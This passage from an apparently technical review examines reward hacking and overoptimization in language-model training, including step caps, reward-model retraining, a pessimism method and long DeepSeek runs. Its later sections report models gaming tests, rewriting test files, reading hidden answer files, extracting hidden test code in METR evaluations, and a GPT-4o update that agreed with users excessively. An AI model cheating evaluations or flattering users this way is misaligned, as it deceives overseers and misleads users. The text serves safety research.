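which is βd log *k* more than a single round would give over the same distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, a single round peaks at *d* = 2.7 with a true reward of 1.36. Four rounds of that length would reach *d* = 10.9 and a reward of 5.4. Retraining reduces the harm from drifting away from the data, which β measures. It does nothing about the part of the loss that α captures, such as the effect of random noise in the proxy.

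Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too many or too short. The number of labels also limits the number of rounds. If a developer divided 90,000 comparisons into 45 rounds and trained each reward model only on its own share, every model would have 2,000 comparisons. Proxies in these experiments barely beat chance when they had fewer than about 2,000. Each round still needs a stopping point, because a long round against one reward model can lead to overoptimization before the next model replaces it.

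Training on new outputs is not enough to prevent a decline if the judge stays fixed, as it does in online DPO. There the policy trains on stories it has just written, so the training data always match its current behaviour, but several of Raychev and colleagues' policies still declined after a peak.

### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

Pessimism can make the choice of *n* less important. Huang and colleagues applied it by limiting how far the distribution of selected outputs could move from the reference policy. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lowered the score of each unfamiliar answer.

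Their method, called caution, adds a second network that learns to reproduce some of the reward model's internal features. This network trains only on typical answers, which the language model generates for practice problems. Its prediction error should be small on similar answers and larger on unusual ones. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and then selects the best of *n* answers as usual. The name refers to curiosity in reinforcement learning, where a similar prediction error earns the agent a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states.

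Yu and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and up to 512 samples per problem. They used school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems (MATH-500) and a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The extra network trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any *n*, followed by the accuracy at *n* = 512:

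| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

As *n* increased, accuracy on GSM8K with the reward model alone rose and then fell by nearly 8 points, while with caution it rose higher and fell by only 1.5 points. Yu and colleagues describe performance as improving monotonically with *n*, which doesn't quite fit that 1.5-point drop. The 15.5% gain they report compares the best result with caution to the reward model's result at 512 samples. With 512 samples for both, the gain is 9.6 percentage points, or about 13% in relative terms.

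A designer using caution on GSM8K could therefore set *n* to 512 without knowing where the peak was and lose little accuracy. The designer would still need to tune the strength of the penalty. In a separate test with 512 samples, weights were set on a scale from 0 (the reward model alone) to 1 (caution alone). Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 gave 80.2% and 81.0% accuracy, while a weight of 0.2 gave 72.5%, barely better than no caution. Yu and colleagues expect the best weight to depend on the task and the reward model.

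Larger versions of the network that measures familiarity reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but led to slightly worse answers. Yu and colleagues think this happened because the larger networks also predicted the features of unusual answers well, which made those answers harder to detect.

On the two harder datasets, using caution alone, by selecting the most familiar answer, was more accurate than the one combination of reward model and caution that Yu and colleagues report for them. Including the reward model's score therefore lowered accuracy even with the pessimistic correction. Part of the benefit of caution may also come from formatting. In one example, the reward model gave its highest score out of 1,000 answers to a long, wrong solution that ignored the required answer format, and caution moved it to 996th place. A wrong answer in the usual style and format could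 look just as familiar as a correct one, and caution would then not lower its score.

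## Stronger optimizers under a fixed limit: experiments and training reports

A developer who has found a good limit for one training run may keep it when the next run uses a larger model or a faster training method. Whether the limit still works depends on how the optimizer has become stronger, which can happen in four ways: each training step can change the policy more, the policy can be a larger network, training can start from a model that has already learned an exploit, or the agent can search for exploits during a single attempt at a task.

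| What becomes stronger | Rollout length *k* | Number of training steps | Number of samples *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change per step | Limits compounding error, not distance | Limits distance only if each step is limited too | Unaffected, because sampling involves no training |
| Size of the policy | Limits compounding error, not distance | Limits the number of updates, but the true reward may peak after fewer of them | Still caps the density ratio, now relative to the larger policy |
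| Knowledge of exploits at the start | Even one step can be enough for an exploit | Exploitation may take far fewer steps | Still caps the density ratio, but from a higher base rate |
| Search within an attempt | Limits the length of each simulated plan, not how many the agent tries | Has no effect once training is over | Counts whole attempts, not the tries inside each one |

### Larger changes per step

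If no training step moves the policy by more than δ in total variation distance, then *T* steps move it by at most *T*δ. With δ = 0.001, a cap of 400 steps keeps the policy within 0.4 of where it started. If a higher learning rate doubles δ, the same cap allows a distance of 0.8. Without a limit on δ, the cap doesn't limit the distance.

Like a KL limit, this limit does little to keep rare outputs rare, since a policy within 0.4 of its starting point could still produce a one-in-a-million output 40% of the time. A limit on how much each step can raise an output's probability also compounds over the run, so to match best-of-16, each step of a 400-step run could raise that probability by at most 0.7%.

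In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured how much the timing of exploitation depends on training settings. They trained language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters to solve programming problems in environments with known loopholes, in 325 runs covering 33 combinations of settings. For each run, they recorded the onset of hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers used a loophole. With the same starting model, the onset shifted when they changed the learning rate, the number of answers sampled per problem or the order of the problems. Sampling more answers per problem made hacking start sooner, and ordering the problems from easy to hard made hacking worse.

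The number of answers matters because training can only reinforce an exploit that the policy has produced. If 0.1% of answers contain the exploit, it appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 answers and in 6.2% of groups of 64. A developer who increases the group size to get a more reliable training signal also makes the exploit more likely to appear during training, even with the same number of steps.

The onset also varied between runs with identical settings. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the median onset of five others with the same settings, the prediction was off by about 24% on average. A cap tuned on one run can therefore be wrong for the next, even if the developer changes nothing.

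To predict the onset with less compute, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks how likely the policy is to give a correct answer, a hack or some other answer to each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model to estimate how each batch of sampled answers changes these probabilities. They then predicted the median onset for the larger model under eight new combinations of settings, with an error of 11.3%. They also used the simulator to choose an order of problems that made training last 96.6% longer before the onset of hacking.

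A developer could use such a simulator to reset a step cap for a larger model without repeating the whole search. But the new run has to draw on the same pool of problems, and the developer needs a way to detect the hacks in the earlier runs. Onset as defined here would also be a poor stopping point, because half the answers are already hacks by then.

A cap on optimization steps can fail even if the learning rate and group size stay the same. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that using a random 20% of the original training data, with all other settings unchanged, sped up the whole course of training, including the part where the policy learns to fool the judge that supplies its reward. After any given number of steps, the policy had trained on each remaining problem about five times as often as it would have with the full dataset. It performed worse on new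 problems, but its ability to convince the judge carried over to them more easily than its ability to solve problems correctly.

### Larger policies

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) is an early systematic study of optimizer strength. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. Their main experiments varied the size of the policy by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also varied the number of training steps in the Atari game, the precision of the actions in traffic control and the amount of infection testing in the pandemic task.

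The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of these it fell abruptly at some policy size. In one traffic task, the policy controlled a car joining a highway. The true objective was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller policies merged into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger policies stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway kept their speed while the passengers on the ramp did not move. Testing only the smaller policies would have given little warning of this.

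The total of five seems to cover only the experiments on policy size. It excludes an Atari proxy that underweighted smooth movement, although training longer on that proxy first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. Larger policies weren't always harmful. When the Atari proxy rewarded survival and penalized shooting, they steered better, survived longer and scored more points in the actual game.

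Pan and colleagues also tested whether a developer could detect exploitation without measuring the true reward. The proxy and the true reward remained positively correlated in most tasks, even for policies that exploited the proxy, so a high correlation did not guarantee safety. They then tried to identify bad policies by their distance from a smaller, trusted policy. Each of the three distance measures scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%, so the amount of policy shift was not a reliable sign of exploitation.

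Recent studies of language models disagree about how capability affects reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained models in small grid worlds that measure safety separately from the reward. Training raised the reward but didn't improve safety, and sometimes reduced it. This pattern held for models of up to 14 billion parameters. In *SpecBench* (2026), which tests finished coding agents, less capable models hacked more than more capable ones, although all scored about equally well on the validation tests. Hacking also increased with the size of the program the agent had to write.

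These results can both be true. Pan and colleagues trained every policy on a faulty reward, and a larger network could learn more complicated ways to exploit it. *SpecBench* compares models after training, and a more capable model can write the program as intended more often. The right step cap depends on when the true reward peaks during training, and the evidence on that is also mixed. Gao and colleagues found that policy size barely changed the KL divergence at the peak, but Raychev and colleagues found that the true reward peaked after fewer steps for a larger policy. A developer therefore can't assume that a cap tuned on a small policy is safe for a larger one.

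### Starting models that already know an exploit

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of what a model learns before reinforcement learning. The task is to combine a set of numbers into a formula that equals a target. The model receives a problem file and a test file and can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 only if the formula solves the original problem. A model can therefore earn the proxy reward by changing the target or rewriting the test to always pass.

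When the researchers trained eight models directly on the proxy, only two learned to hack. The others got better at the actual task despite the flawed reward. They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers kept only solutions that passed the test, a common way to filter training data, but this also kept the successful hacks, which made up about 1.2% of the solutions (fewer than 200).

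After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked, but hacking rose quickly in some of them during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues state that all the models learned to exploit the proxy within 100 steps, but this overstates their results, because Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked at all and two smaller models stayed below 20%. Two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, reached hacking rates of 80–90% during training and over 96% in the final evaluation. A cap of a few hundred steps could therefore be low enough for a model without this fine-tuning and far too high for the same model after it. A developer who measured the hacking rate just before reinforcement learning would have seen almost no difference between the two.

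Models hacked earlier when 10% or 20% of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples were hacks than when 5% were. But for one model, Llama 3.2 3B, the hacking rate eventually reached about 80% in all three cases.

The training algorithm helps to explain how a rare exploit can spread so quickly. Khalifa and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and compares their rewards. The weight that an answer receives in the update is

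(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If eight of 16 answers pass the test, each passing answer has a weight of 1. If only one passes, its weight is about 3.9. An exploit that succeeds on a problem the model can't otherwise solve therefore gets a much larger weight than an ordinary correct answer.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives a condition for when hacks take over. It divides outputs into correct ones (G), hacks that the verifier wrongly accepts (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, s̄ is the average direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make those outputs more likely, and *q* is the share of hacks among the accepted outputs. In an idealized version of training with infinitely small steps, this share grows if and only if

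(s̄_H − s̄_G) · (s̄_G − s̄_N) + q‖s̄_H − s̄_G‖² > 0

The part before the plus sign can be negative, for example when learning to solve problems correctly makes hacks relatively less likely. The part after it is never negative and grows with *q*. Suppose the two parts are −0.2 and *q* × 1. If hacks make up 10% of accepted outputs, their share falls, but if they make up 30%, it rises. A rising share makes further growth more likely. This is one way a starting model that knows exploits can behave very differently from one that doesn't.

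The starting share of hacks is not enough to set a step cap, because the directions s̄ change as the policy learns. Deng and colleagues saw this in practice when, in one of their comparisons, the starting model that hacked more often took longer to reach the onset.

### Search within a single attempt

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them consider several approaches in one attempt. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) tested whether such models exploit a flawed reward faster. The researchers gave extra reward to any response that contained the word "absolutely" and trained models for 100 steps. Models that reasoned first began exploiting the flaw sooner, but by the end both kinds used the word in nearly every response. A step cap chosen for a model that doesn't reason first would have come too late for a model that does.

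Agents that can run commands and observe the results can search much further, even without training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave language models text-based games and a simulated file system with deliberately placed opportunities to cheat. In one experiment, the models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and the answer in a hidden file. Two of the five models never cheated. The other three often needed several games to find the file, but once they had read it, they almost always read it again in later games.

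No training took place during these games, so a cap on training steps could not have stopped the search. Each series of ten games was also a single sample (*n* = 1). Instructions forbidding hacking reduced but did not eliminate it in related experiments on single games, and most models hacked more as the games became harder.

The factor-*n* guarantee still holds for such agents, but it compares best-of-*n* with a single attempt, which already includes the search. Suppose an agent can make 50 tries during one attempt, each with an independent 1% chance of uncovering an exploit. It finds an exploit in 39% of attempts. If the reward model prefers exploits, best-of-16 would return an exploit more than 99.9% of the time. To limit this search, a developer has to restrict what the agent can do within each attempt, for example by capping the number of commands or test submissions.

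Searches of this kind can distort the evaluation of an advanced model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, used software tasks to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same basic agent setup. In some cases, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

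The time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts these cases:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR adds that the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

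The same attempts produced scores of 11.3 and 270 hours, which differ by a factor of more than 20. No limit on *k*, training steps or *n* applied to what the model did during those attempts. The difference doesn't measure how much the search improved the model's results, because a model that cheated on a task might have solved it honestly if cheating had been impossible.

### Step caps in large training runs

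Developers rarely explain why they stopped a training run when they did. A clear exception is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained its reasoning model R1. The second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek waited until the last 400 steps to use rewards from reward models trained on preferences, because more steps with such rewards "may lead to reward hacking". In the supporting figure, the reward rises during training while performance on the programming benchmark CodeForces falls.

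This is good evidence that DeepSeek saw a problem, but weaker evidence that the cap of 400 steps solved it. The figure shows one decline and doesn't compare final models trained with different caps. CodeForces also measures programming, whereas the reward model scored helpfulness. Training on general requests might weaken a model's programming even with a perfect reward model. A second run with the same data but without the preference reward would help show whether the data or the reward caused the decline.

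The effect of the 400-step limit also depends on DeepSeek's other settings, including how far the policy could move between rounds of sampling. GRPO stops rewarding an increase in an output's probability once that probability reaches 1 + ε times its original value. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in an earlier stage and kept most of its settings for this one, so the threshold was probably 11 times the original value. With ε at 0.2, it would be 1.2 times. The company found that a low ε weakened learning and a high one could make training unstable. A developer who copied the 400-step limit but not these settings could end up with a very different policy.

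An older measurement from the AI company Anthropic gives the limit in training samples instead of steps. According to Lambert's textbook, researchers split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then optimized a policy against only one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model no longer carried over to the other. A limit counted in samples depends less on batch size, but it would still change with the learning rate or a different reward model.

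Stopping early helps only if the developer has a reason to stop. Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and withdrew three days later because the model agreed with almost anything users said. Part of the reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the main rewards during training. The automated tests looked good, and users who tried the update preferred it to the previous version. Expert testers felt that something was off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured excessive agreement. A rule that ended training when test scores fell would not have stopped this run. An earlier checkpoint might have been better, but nobody can tell without measuring agreement at several points in the run.

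Developers can also choose among finished checkpoints using a measure that training did not target. According to Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, released a checkpoint that did better on mathematics, programming and reasoning than the checkpoints whose chat responses got the highest scores from language model judges.

### Long runs without a lasting decline

DeepSeek's report also contains the strongest evidence that training doesn't always need to be short. R1-Zero, a related model, trained for 10,400 steps, 26 times as many as the preference phase of R1. Its accuracy on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy improved markedly after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, so a cap of 8,000 steps would have missed that gain.

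The reward in this run came from rules and programs that checked whether answers were correct and in the required format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. Checking the final answer to a mathematics problem leaves little room for exploitation, so a policy can train on that reward for a long time. The run doesn't show that a policy could train for 10,400 steps against a learned reward model without exploiting it.

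R1-Zero did not stay close to its starting point. DeepSeek penalized KL divergence from the reference policy with a weight of only 0.001, and it replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also resets the reference policy during long training on rewards that a program can verify, and it attributes stable training over hundreds of thousands of steps to its changes to the training algorithm. The researchers found resets especially useful after KL divergence jumped or validation performance declined, and training continued to improve after the resets.

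Resetting the reference policy weakens the penalty considerably. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward/β). If that policy becomes the new reference, the next interval multiplies by the same factor again. After *i* intervals, the effective penalty relative to the original policy has weight β/*i*. By this calculation, 26 intervals at 0.001 would be equivalent to a single penalty of about 0.00004, although R1-Zero probably didn't reach the best policy in every interval.

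Resets can also work with a learned reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resets with a penalty of β/*i* that keeps the original reference. The two should lead to the same policies in theory, but resets did better in practice. In a summarization test with a 1-billion-parameter policy and 1,500 total training steps, waiting longer between resets gave a higher true reward for the same KL divergence. The experiment was small, but it suggests that more steps against the same reference are not always worse, even with a learned reward.

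A long training run that shows no problems on its own task may still have taught the model to exploit flaws elsewhere. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training but afterwards learned mainly from example answers. It reports that reward hacking is associated with training dominated by reinforcement learning. It cautions that the two models differ in all their later training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, let alone the effect of its length.

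To find out whether stopping earlier would have helped, a developer would have to measure exploitation at several checkpoints of the same run, and repeat the run because the point at which exploitation begins varies by chance. METR had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, so its results show how often the finished model cheated but not when it began cheating during training.
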